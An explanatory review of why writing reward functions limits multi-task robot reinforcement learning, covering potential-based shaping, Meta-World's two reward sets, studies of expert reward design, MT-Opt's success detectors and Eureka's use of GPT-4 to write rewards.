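# The cost of specifying rewards in multi-task reinforcement learning

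## What a reward is, and the two things it must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In robotics, the agent controls a machine such as an arm with a gripper, and much of the practice takes place in a physics simulator, where the agent can make many attempts without damaging the machine.

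A person uses the reward to specify what the robot should do. The same learning algorithm can train an arm to open a drawer or to close it, depending on the reward. A robot that must do many tasks therefore needs many rewards, and someone or something has to supply each one. This is a chore for a single task, but for hundreds of tasks it may become the largest part of the work. The amount of work depends on what makes a reward usable.

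### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Most robot problems also have a horizon, the number of steps after which an attempt, or episode, ends. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot arm at a table, the state includes the joint angles and the positions of the objects, and an action might be a small movement of the hand plus a command to the gripper.

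A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Running it for one episode produces a series of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In multi-task reinforcement learning, a task is a whole decision process with its own reward function. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) lets the transition rule, starting states and reward differ between tasks, but keeps the sets of states and actions the same so that one policy can run on all of them.

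Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one policy on a fixed set of tasks. The policy π(a|s, z) receives a label z along with the state. With ten tasks, z is usually a list of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and the one for the current task 1. The objective is the expected return averaged over tasks:

J(π) = average over tasks i of E[r₀ⁱ + γr₁ⁱ + γ²r₂ⁱ + …]

where rₜⁱ is the reward at step t of task i. Researchers score the policy on the tasks it trained on, so nothing in this objective asks for skill at anything new. The average also adds up numbers from different reward functions, so a task whose formula produces large numbers weighs more.

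Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) aims at new tasks. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a neat way to see it. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a function f that takes in data, meaning the states, actions and rewards of past episodes, and returns a policy. Normally people design f. In meta-RL the computer learns part or all of it. An inner loop applies f, with adjustable parameters θ, to a few episodes from one task. An outer loop changes θ so that the resulting policies do better across the training tasks:

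J(θ) = average over training tasks i of E[return on task i of the policy f_θ(Dᵢ)]

where Dᵢ is the data from task i. The test comes on held-out tasks. McLean and colleagues give the agent ten episodes to adapt to each unseen task and only then measure how well it does.

Dᵢ contains rewards, so an agent needs a reward function for a new task before it can adapt in this way. Meta-RL may reduce the practice a new task takes, but in this standard form somebody still has to specify the task's reward.

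### A reward for picking up a cube

Pick-and-place is a good example because it is about the simplest task that has stages. A robot must grasp a cube and carry it to a goal point in the air. ManiSkill, an open-source robot simulator, has a working reward for it, in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*. Its core is three terms:

reward = [1 − tanh(5 × hand-to-cube distance)] + grasp + grasp × [1 − tanh(5 × cube-to-goal distance)]

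Distances are in metres, and "grasp" is 1 if the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows, so each bracket is 1 when the distance is zero and close to 0 when it is large. The last bracket is multiplied by the grasp term, so the distance to the goal does not affect the reward until the robot holds the cube.

Here is the formula at three moments of an imagined episode:

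| Moment | Hand to cube | Cube to goal | Reaching term | Grasp term | Placing term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 cm | 25 cm | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper has just closed on the cube | 1 cm | 25 cm | 0.95 | 1 | 0.15 | 2.10 |
| Cube nearly at the goal | 1 cm | 5 cm | 0.95 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.71 |

Once the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal, another term adds at most 1 for holding the arm still. When the cube is in place and the arm has almost stopped, the code replaces the sum with a fixed reward of 5.

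That last condition is also the task's success metric, the yes-or-no test of whether the robot did the job. Researchers train the policy on the reward and evaluate it with the success metric. A policy that hovers 5 cm from the goal for a whole episode earns a fairly high total reward but has a success rate of zero. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) gives every task a separate success metric because the value of the reward does not directly show how successful a policy is. Most of these metrics are distance thresholds of a few centimetres, though the hammering task requires the nail to travel more than 9 cm into the block.

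The success metric can also be used as a reward that is 1 on success and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward, and it is 0 at all three moments in the table. The ManiSkill formula is a dense reward. It scores partial progress at each step, so it puts the three moments in the right order. Sparse and dense rewards differ by degree, and a formula written to be dense can turn out close to sparse. For example, *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) found that the official dense reward for closing a drawer in Meta-World is mostly binary in practice.

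### The reward must be observable

To compute a number at each step, the ManiSkill code needs five quantities.

| Quantity | Where the code uses it | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position | Reaching term | Follows from the joint sensors |
| Cube position | Reaching and placing terms, success test | No built-in sensor measures it; software must infer it from camera images |
| Goal position | Placing term, success test | Whoever sets the task supplies it |
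| Whether the gripper holds the cube | Grasp and placing terms | Needs a workaround |
| Joint speeds | Stillness term, success test | Joint sensors measure them |

A comment in the code suggests checking the grasp by testing whether the gripper can close fully. The main difficulty is the cube's position, which a simulator has exactly because it placed the cube. Researchers call such information privileged state. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a study of robot control from camera images, makes a similar distinction. The robot's own sensors measure joint positions and velocities, while the object's position and velocity come from the simulator during training and must come from images afterwards.

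ManiSkill lets a user hide the cube's position from the policy and give it only camera images, while the reward function still reads the position from the simulator. This works well for training in simulation, because the finished policy doesn't need a reward to run. But if the robot has to learn or adapt outside the simulator, or if nobody has built a simulation of the task, the reward function has no cube position to read.

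*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), which studies how to control physical systems from partial measurements, notes that researchers in such settings commonly assume the reward is observable even when the full state is hidden. In the paper's experiments, computing the reward from the true state while the agent predicted values from an estimated state destabilised training whenever the two states disagreed. Estimating the reward as well fixed the problem.

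Sparse rewards also need privileged information. The success test for the cube compares the cube's position with the goal, so it needs the same measurement as the dense formula. The test is easier to replace, because making a yes-or-no judgement from a photograph takes less precision than measuring a distance to the centimetre. But a robot with cameras has no built-in way to make that judgement, so one has to be added.

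### The reward must also be learnable

Suppose an untrained policy, moving more or less at random, succeeds in one episode out of 10,000. With a sparse reward, every failed episode returns 0, whether the agent nearly grasped the cube or never came close to it. These failures give the agent no basis for changing its behaviour, so its chance of success stays the same. The first success takes 1/p episodes on average, where p is the chance of success per episode, so the average here is 10,000. There is a 37% chance (0.9999 to the power 10,000) of no success in the first 10,000 episodes. Learning from a success also requires identifying which actions in that episode mattered.

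Müller and Kudenko (2026) observed this pattern in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They trained simulated arms with sparse rewards on tasks such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five runs per configuration. Runs in which the arm reached the goal by chance soon converged to the best policy. In many others it never reached the goal, and those runs scored zero throughout.

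How much this matters depends on the task. Krack and colleagues compared reward types on eight Meta-World tasks, training for at most one million steps. The agent could learn some tasks, such as closing a window, from the sparse reward alone. Most needed either the dense reward or a sparse reward with extra guidance from a learned model, and one, an assembly task, wasn't learned with any reward they tried. A million steps is about 2,000 episodes at the benchmark's usual 500 steps each, so an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per episode would have had an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison used a single algorithm with default settings, and a method that explores better could presumably learn more of the tasks from the sparse reward alone.

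The two demands conflict. The cube reward is learnable because it includes distances, but a real robot cannot measure those distances. Krack and colleagues make the general point that dense rewards are hard to design and usually need privileged state that exists only in simulation. A sparse reward requires fewer measurements, but an agent may learn nothing from it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

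Another problem with dense rewards is that they can change which behaviour is best. Suppose that in the cube task the episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds. With 30 steps left, a robot that hovers 5 cm from the goal earns 2.71 a step, or about 81 in total, which is more than the 5 it would earn by finishing. If the episode instead always runs to its full length, a robot that finishes earns 5 a step, or 150 in total, so finishing is better. The best behaviour under the same formula therefore depends on whether success ends the episode, which the formula's author may not have considered.

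Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to make a task easier to learn. Researchers have long known that the added terms can lead to unintended behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, repeatedly collecting the bonus for progress.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids it. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that is higher the more promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

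F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on the original reward plus F. The extra reward pays for a rise in potential and charges for a fall.

The best policy stays the same because the extra terms cancel. Over an episode of T steps the discounted sum of F is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the episode started. It shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

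In the cube example, let the potential be the reward from the table divided by five, which is 0.05 at the start, 0.42 at the grasp and 0.54 near the goal. Let success give a reward of 1 and end the episode, and set γ = 1 for simplicity. Moving from the start to the grasp gives 0.37, and moving from the grasp to near the goal gives 0.12. The potential falls to zero when the episode ends, so the last step gives 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, for a total of 0.95. A robot that drops the cube and returns to the start loses the 0.37 it gained by grasping, so it gains nothing by grasping and dropping in a loop. A robot that hovers near the goal gets 0 per step, then loses 0.54 when time runs out, and ends with a total of −0.05. The difference in total reward between finishing and hovering is still 1, as it was under the sparse reward, but the agent now gets a signal at its first useful movement, long before its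 first success.

In episodes of finite length, the guarantee holds only if the final state's potential is zero, as Müller and Kudenko point out. Otherwise the hovering robot would keep its 0.54 at the end and outrank a robot that never touched the cube, although both failed. For endless problems, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) requires only that the potential be bounded. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) limits the original result to problems that either never end or finish in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

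The theorem is general because it leaves the potential "otherwise arbitrary", but this means it also covers potentials that don't help the agent, such as one that is zero everywhere. Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of a potential's quality on a door-opening task. They built the potential from comparisons between pairs of images and deliberately corrupted a set share of the comparisons. The more accurate the comparisons were, the faster the agent learned. Even when every comparison was wrong, it eventually learned to earn the sparse reward through its own exploration. The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, while the quality of the potential affects how fast the agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial estimates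 of future reward, and that adding a constant to the whole potential can increase that benefit.

Someone therefore has to choose a good potential for each task, since the one for the cube is no use for a drawer. Müller and Kudenko write that this typically takes expert knowledge and substantial engineering. Shaping doesn't help with observability either, because the potential in the example needs the cube's position, just as the dense reward did. Krack and colleagues computed their potential from two camera images instead. They acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds, because an image shows only part of the state, so two different states can look identical. They consider this a small problem in Meta-World, where two cameras usually capture the whole scene, and they note that a model with memory could restore the guarantee.

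### Meta-World

Much of the evidence on rewards for many tasks comes from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks that Yu and colleagues built for a single Sawyer robot arm at a table. The tasks include opening doors, drawers and windows, pressing buttons, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, hammering a nail, and putting a puck on a shelf. Each action is four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper.

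McLean and colleagues list the 39 numbers that make up the observation in every task. The first 18 describe the current step. Three give the position of the hand, one gives how far the gripper is open, seven give the position (three) and orientation (four) of the first object, and seven do the same for the second object, or are zero if there is none. The next 18 are the same measurements from the previous step, and the last three give the position of the goal. The policy therefore receives exact object positions at every step.

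Researchers use four main task sets:

| Task set | Training | Test | What the agent receives about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 tasks | The same 10 | Task label and goal position |
| MT50 | 50 tasks | The same 50 | Task label and goal position |
| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 held-out tasks | Neither; it must find out by trial |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 held-out tasks | Neither; it must find out by trial |

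MT stands for multi-task and ML for meta-learning. The ten tasks of MT10 are reach, push, pick and place, open a door, open a drawer, close a drawer, press a button from above, insert a peg, open a window and open a box. The score on all four sets is the success rate averaged over the test tasks. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the official documentation, describes object and goal positions as fixed in MT10 and MT50, but McLean and colleagues vary them and evaluate each task on 50 goal locations.

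Besides the 50 tasks that give MT50 its name, Yu and colleagues count each placement of the object and goal as a task, which brings the total to 2,500. They call a change of placement parametric variation, and a change from reaching for a puck to opening a window non-parametric variation. This distinction determines how much work it takes to specify the rewards, because moving the goal only changes a number in the existing formula, while going from a puck to a window requires a new formula.

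Meta-World's pick-and-place reward has the same stages as ManiSkill's but needs more inputs: the positions of the hand, each finger pad, the object and the target, the starting positions of the hand and object, and how far the gripper is open. The reward is 10 once the object is within 5 cm of the target. Yu and colleagues wrote a shaped reward for each of the 50 tasks (the benchmark has since had two versions of them) because they wanted existing algorithms to be able to learn each task on its own before anyone tried learning them together. The rewards are learnable because they were designed by hand, and observable because the simulator supplies their inputs. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that a real robot often has no direct access to the poses of objects, and they suggested camera images and sparse rewards as a direction for later work.

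## The case that writing a reward for each task limits the number of tasks

Yu and colleagues needed 50 rewards for Meta-World, all for short tasks at one table. A robot for homes or warehouses would face far more tasks. One view is that people can write a reward for any single task with enough effort, but that the effort per reward doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, and may increase.

The reward for a new task usually needs new variables. The reward for opening a drawer depends on how far out the drawer is, the reward for opening a door depends on the angle of its hinge, and the reward for covering a bowl with a cloth depends on how much of the bowl still shows. Outside a simulator, someone has to build a way to measure each of these.

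The designer must then make the task solvable and train a policy to check that it is. If the policy fails after millions of steps, the designer can't tell from the failure which term in the formula caused it, so they change something and train again.

A policy may also earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows such flaws in HumanoidBench, a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, using one scripted controller that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place. Both reached at least 75% on the benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling. Designers often find such flaws only by watching a trained policy, and they have to train again after each fix.

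By the argument so far, 50 tasks would take about 50 times as much work as one. But the rewards also have to suit each other, because multi-task training averages the returns. Suppose one task pays up to 1,200 per step and another up to 10. Improving the first by 1% of its maximum adds 12 per step, which is more than the agent would gain by going from complete failure to perfection on the other. Yu and colleagues add that differences in reward scale or structure can keep the learning algorithm from detecting that two tasks are related, even when the same policy is best for both. If a new reward can't be made to fit, the designer has to revise the old ones and test them again.

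The argument about scale is the easiest to answer, because a designer can fix a range in advance and keep every reward inside it, and some learning algorithms rescale rewards themselves. Meta-World adopted a common range, but only after a full set of rewards had been written without one.

### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

McLean and colleagues reconstructed this history in 2025. The first set, V1, began as a single reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. It paid the robot for following a fixed sequence:

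1. Move the gripper above the object and open it.
2. Move down.
3. Close the gripper once it is near enough, and keep it closed from then on.
4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Move down to the goal.

The developers adapted this template to other tasks by removing the steps a task didn't need, such as the grasp when the task is only to reach a point. This saved work and went reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of training on the reward would produce a policy with a high success rate. The rewards could also be large. The V1 reward for pick-and-place starts slightly below zero and rises to about 1,200 per step on success.

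For the second set, V2, the developers wrote 50 mostly unique reward functions to meet four criteria. They tested whether the tasks could be solved with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Criterion | What the developers achieved |
|---|---|
| PPO can reach a high success rate within 20 million steps | About 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks |
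| The reward is "minimally opinionated": it causes no motion that the success metric doesn't call for | The rewards reflect key states, such as holding the object, but contain little about avoiding obstacles |
| Rewards differ little in scale between tasks | Each runs from roughly 0.1 to 10 |
| The reward depends only on the current state | The rewards contain no explicit information about time |

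The developers found it difficult to satisfy the first three criteria at once. The usual way to help a struggling algorithm is to add guidance, but guidance tells the robot how to do the task, and each added term can shift the scale. They also found PPO did significantly better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1, so the common range was based partly on what suited one algorithm.

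Their method was to write each reward as a set of soft geometric conditions, such as "the gripper is close to the handle". Each condition has a value between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when it holds. To require two conditions a and b together, the code uses the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.5, so a condition that already holds doesn't change the result. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the result is about 0.09, so the agent gains little until it improves the worse of the two. The reward is the final value multiplied by 10. This keeps the rewards on one scale without much effort. But the developers still got difficult tasks to work by trial and error, adding conditions until PPO learned them.

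Replacing the rewards also made results harder to compare. V2 overwrote V1 without clear documentation, and researchers then compared algorithms that had trained on different rewards. Some of these published comparisons were misleading, because the algorithms McLean and colleagues tested generally scored higher under V2. Their new release keeps both sets of rewards available and does not add a third.

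A rough calculation shows how much testing such a set could need. Assume that each of the 50 rewards goes through five revisions, and that the designer tests each revision with one run of 20 million steps:

50 tasks × 5 revisions × 20 million steps = 5 billion steps

The total is 5 billion steps, or 10 million episodes of 500 steps each. A 51st task would add 100 million steps if the other rewards stayed as they were. If it forced a change in the common scale, checking the other 50 tasks once would add another 1 billion. These figures assume one run per revision, which is a low standard. McLean and colleagues used ten random seeds for each experiment, and using ten here would raise the 5 billion steps to 50 billion.

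Simulated steps take little computing time, though. McLean and colleagues report that training on all 50 tasks together took about 25 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. People who can look at a failed policy and work out what to change are probably scarcer than computing time.

### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward using trial and error. The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for a task much simpler than any in Meta-World.

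The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of rewarding each situation according to how good it looks, even though the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time.

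An invented example shows how a reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when its values seem sensible. The agent gets 1 point per step when it isn't hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. An agent doing the task properly is fed for 80 steps, walks to the water hungry and thirsty for 60, and walks back hungry for 60, so its total is 80 − 60 + 30 = 50. An agent that never eats and stands at the water drinking is thirsty on about 20 steps and not on the other 180, so its total is 90 − 20 = 70. The reward therefore favours the agent that never eats.

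Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted the reward to their algorithm or its settings, so it worked well there but not more widely. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 versions of the four-number reward while changing the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm. The rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. If this holds for robot tasks, a new algorithm could require a new set of rewards. In Meta-World, however, the V2 rewards, which the developers tuned with PPO, also helped algorithms of a quite different type.

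Simple grids might understate or overstate the problem, so it helps to look at rewards that researchers have published for a practical purpose. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. (Three of these researchers also worked on the study by Booth and colleagues.) They judged that 13 of the 19, including eight of the ten studied in detail, used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or steering straight. None of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

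Knox and colleagues then calculated the total reward each paper's reward function would give a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten focus papers gave enough information for the calculation, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

Knox and colleagues also asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward. Suppose that a successful 10 km trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −100 and staying parked scores 0. The break-even point is one crash per successful trip, or one every 15 km. Even with the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate of the rate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine rewards came from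 a racing video game, which the researchers say shouldn't have to meet real-world standards.

The obvious fix is a larger crash penalty, which would have to be about 1 million in the invented example to require 100,000 km between crashes. But an agent that still drives badly might then learn that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves. In multi-task training, a term that large would also outweigh every other task in the average. A reward that penalizes crashes heavily enough may be very hard to fit into a range of 0 to 10.

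Eight of the teams behind the focus papers told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The researchers suspect they saw no blatant loopholes in the trained cars because the designers would have noticed and removed them. So trial and error catches some errors, at least in the conditions where people test.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) provides direct evidence that requirements get harder to satisfy together. Participants adjusted sliders that set the weights in a reward. Under the usual method, which the researchers call joint design, one setting had to produce the right behaviour in several environments at once. A change that corrected the robot in one environment often broke it in another. Under independent design, participants set the weights for one environment at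 a time. To combine the results, a program treated each set of weights as evidence about a single underlying reward and looked for rewards under which all the chosen behaviours would score well.

Thirty people tried both methods on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, independent design took 51.4% less time. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by following the designed reward instead of the true one.

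Some of the difficulty arises because a joint reward must lie in the overlap between the sets of rewards that produce the right behaviour in each environment. In a follow-up experiment, people took longer when this overlap was small. In another experiment, design time rose with the number of environments, and independent design was clearly faster with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

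The participants were online workers who saw the desired path on screen, so the percentages may not apply to engineers writing code. The environments were also variations of a single task. Different tasks can have different reward functions, which removes much of the conflict that Ratner and colleagues measured. The rewards still need a common scale and structure, and each must handle the variation within its task. For example, one drawer reward has to work for every position of the drawer.

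### Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

For some tasks, the designer cannot write a suitable Markov reward because none exists. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, not on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) examines the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

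*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but the paper proves that each type includes some that no Markov reward can express.

A small example makes the reason clear. A robot drives down a corridor past two pillars and must pass both on the same side. Left twice is fine, and so is right twice. The state is the robot's position, and all routes have the same length. Let the rewards for passing the first pillar be L₁ on the left and R₁ on the right, and let L₂ and R₂ be the rewards at the second. Without discounting, the totals satisfy

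(L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂) = (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂)

The left side adds up the two forbidden routes and the right side the two permitted ones. If both permitted routes earn the best total, V, the right side is 2V, so at least one forbidden route must earn V or more. Therefore, no choice of the four numbers makes both permitted routes better than both forbidden ones.

The designer can solve this by adding to the state which side the robot chose at the first pillar. Meta-World's V1 reward similarly relied on a stored record that the gripper had closed. The developers ruled out such records in V2 because they make the reward depend on something outside the current state. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists.

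The trial and error of writing rewards limits the number of tasks a robot can learn more than the difficulty of expressing some tasks as a reward on the current state. Most of the tasks in Meta-World are about where an object ends up, which such a reward can express. Tasks about the manner or order of doing something are harder to express this way, and for those the designer has to choose what the state should record as well as what to reward.

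### Twelve tasks on seven real robots

In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues at Google (2021) tried to avoid reward formulas altogether. They trained one policy on 12 tasks using seven robot arms and bins of plastic food. One task was to lift any object. Seven were to lift a particular kind, such as a carrot or a milk carton. The other four were to place an object on a divided plate, anywhere or in a specified section.

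The reward came from a success detector, a classifier trained to tell whether the robot had done a task. A single neural network took the task label and images from the end of the episode as input, and the robot got 1 for success and 0 for failure. The team no longer had to measure positions or balance reward terms, and rewards had the same scale across tasks, but each task still required some work.

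To train a detector to recognise success, the team began with about 30 minutes of video per task, in which a person demonstrated success and then failures or near misses. Between takes, the person changed the lighting, objects and background so that the detector wouldn't rely on them. As the robots practised, they got into situations that the detector misjudged, so people labelled more images and retrained it. In all, the team labelled about 5,000 images per task. At the same rate, 50 tasks would need 250,000. The team also had to install two side cameras for the detector, because even people often couldn't tell from a single image whether the robot had succeeded.

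The rewards were sparse, so the robots also needed a way to achieve their first successes. The team wrote crude scripts for the simplest tasks. The picking script worked about 10% of the time and the placing script 47%. Policies trained on easy tasks then occasionally succeeded at harder ones, and those successes became the first examples for the harder tasks.

*Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Hausman and Chebotar, 2021) reports that data collection took 9,600 robot hours, or 57 days of continuous operation on seven robots. The robots could produce about 23,000 episodes a day. At that rate, collecting the 10 million episodes in the Meta-World calculation would take 14 months, even with episodes as short as MT-Opt's, which averaged 10 steps.

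Because practice was so expensive, the team wanted to use each episode for several tasks. If an arm tries to lift a carrot but lifts a sausage instead, the episode is a failure for the carrot task and a success for the sausage task. To use the episode for both tasks, the system has to judge it under both rewards, which Kalashnikov and colleagues call task impersonation. They recorded about 758,000 episodes across eight lifting tasks, so judging every episode under all eight rewards takes about 6 million judgements. Adding a ninth lifting task would require about 758,000 more judgements of existing episodes.

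A neural network can make these judgements with little effort, but its mistakes spread to other tasks. On held-out images, the detector for lifting the milk carton wrongly accepted 9% of outcomes from other tasks. Real successes made up 2% of the images for the milk task. If those proportions held in the shared data, false successes would outnumber real ones. Kalashnikov and colleagues warn that such errors give the policy misleading examples and lead to poor performance.

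Sharing could also do harm when the judgements were correct. With training data balanced between tasks, the average success rate was 55% without sharing and 58% when the system shared episodes only among similar tasks. It fell to 35% when every task received every episode, probably because irrelevant failures crowd out the useful ones. The system learns little about placing an object, for example, from hundreds of thousands of failed attempts to lift one. The team grouped similar tasks by hand, so they also had to assign each new task to a group.

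Sharing data between tasks helped MT-Opt learn. It lifted a sausage in 39% of attempts, compared with 3% for a policy trained on the same successes but without the failures from other tasks. This comparison doesn't measure whether sharing data lowers the total work per task. Hausman and Chebotar acknowledged that rigid task definitions restrict the robot to a fixed set of behaviours, and presented a companion system that learned from images of the goal instead.

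### The same complaint in 2026

Success detectors and better simulators haven't removed the problem. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) says the lack of accurate and informative reward models has "severely limited" the use of reinforcement learning on real robots. According to the paper, researchers either label episodes by hand or tune brittle reward functions through extensive trial and error. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, says the effort of designing rewards task by task grows with every task added to a general policy.

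Both groups work on learned models that would replace hand-written rewards, so they have some reason to stress the drawbacks of writing rewards by hand. Liang and colleagues also assume that the effort grows and do not measure it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes trial and error as laborious and error-prone even for experts, but it cites Booth and colleagues for this, so the detailed evidence about how people write rewards is several years older than the complaints. Still, when Lee and colleagues trained a real robot with their own learned model, the results did not fully match those from training with rewards that a person supplied.

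## The case for having language models write the rewards

A reward function is a short program. The core of ManiSkill's reward for picking up a cube is three terms of arithmetic. A large language model, trained on text and code, can write a program that short from a plain description of the task. On this view, people shouldn't have to write a reward for each task. They would describe the task, a model would write the reward, and a computer would do the trial and error that Booth and colleagues found experts doing by hand.

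### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that most later work compares itself with. It runs a search in five steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. It sees no existing reward code, examples or templates.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some fail to run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked.
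3. Each working candidate trains a policy from scratch with PPO, and the policy gets a score on the task's success metric.
4. A script summarises the best candidate's training run as text, listing the value of each reward term and the score at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 reads the best candidate and its summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the search five times from scratch. Each search had five rounds of 16 training runs, for a total of 400 runs.

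The summary matters because a score alone doesn't show which term of the reward needs to change. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one example, a simulated hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The first reward had a single term for how well the orientation matched, and the policy scored 9.29. Given the training summary, GPT-4 added a penalty to discourage fast spinning, and the score rose to 10.43. But the penalty is written incorrectly. Above a speed of 5, the code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is about 0.9 at a speed of 5.01 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the penalty almost disappears when the cube spins fast. The search kept the new version because its score was higher. Each candidate gets only one training run, so the improvement may have been luck.

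Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks, including walking, flying and opening a cabinet, came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20 need two robot hands, for example to pass an object or unscrew a bottle cap. In the abstract, they report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the results section, they report that Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract appears to include ties.

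The expert rewards were the ones researchers had published with the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward, using the same PPO settings for both sides. The benchmarks' developers had tuned those settings for the expert rewards, which should favour the experts. But Ma and colleagues report the best of Eureka's five restarts, chosen from up to 400 candidates using the same metric that decides the comparison. The experts presumably tried several versions too, but nobody knows how many, or whether they were aiming at that metric. The result shows that a large search can usually match a published reward, given a success metric to optimise. It doesn't show that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert on the first attempt, and Eureka's first-round rewards were worse on average than the experts'.

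People and the model also seem to be good at different parts of writing rewards. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from an expert's reward, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka produced on its own, on every task they tried. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

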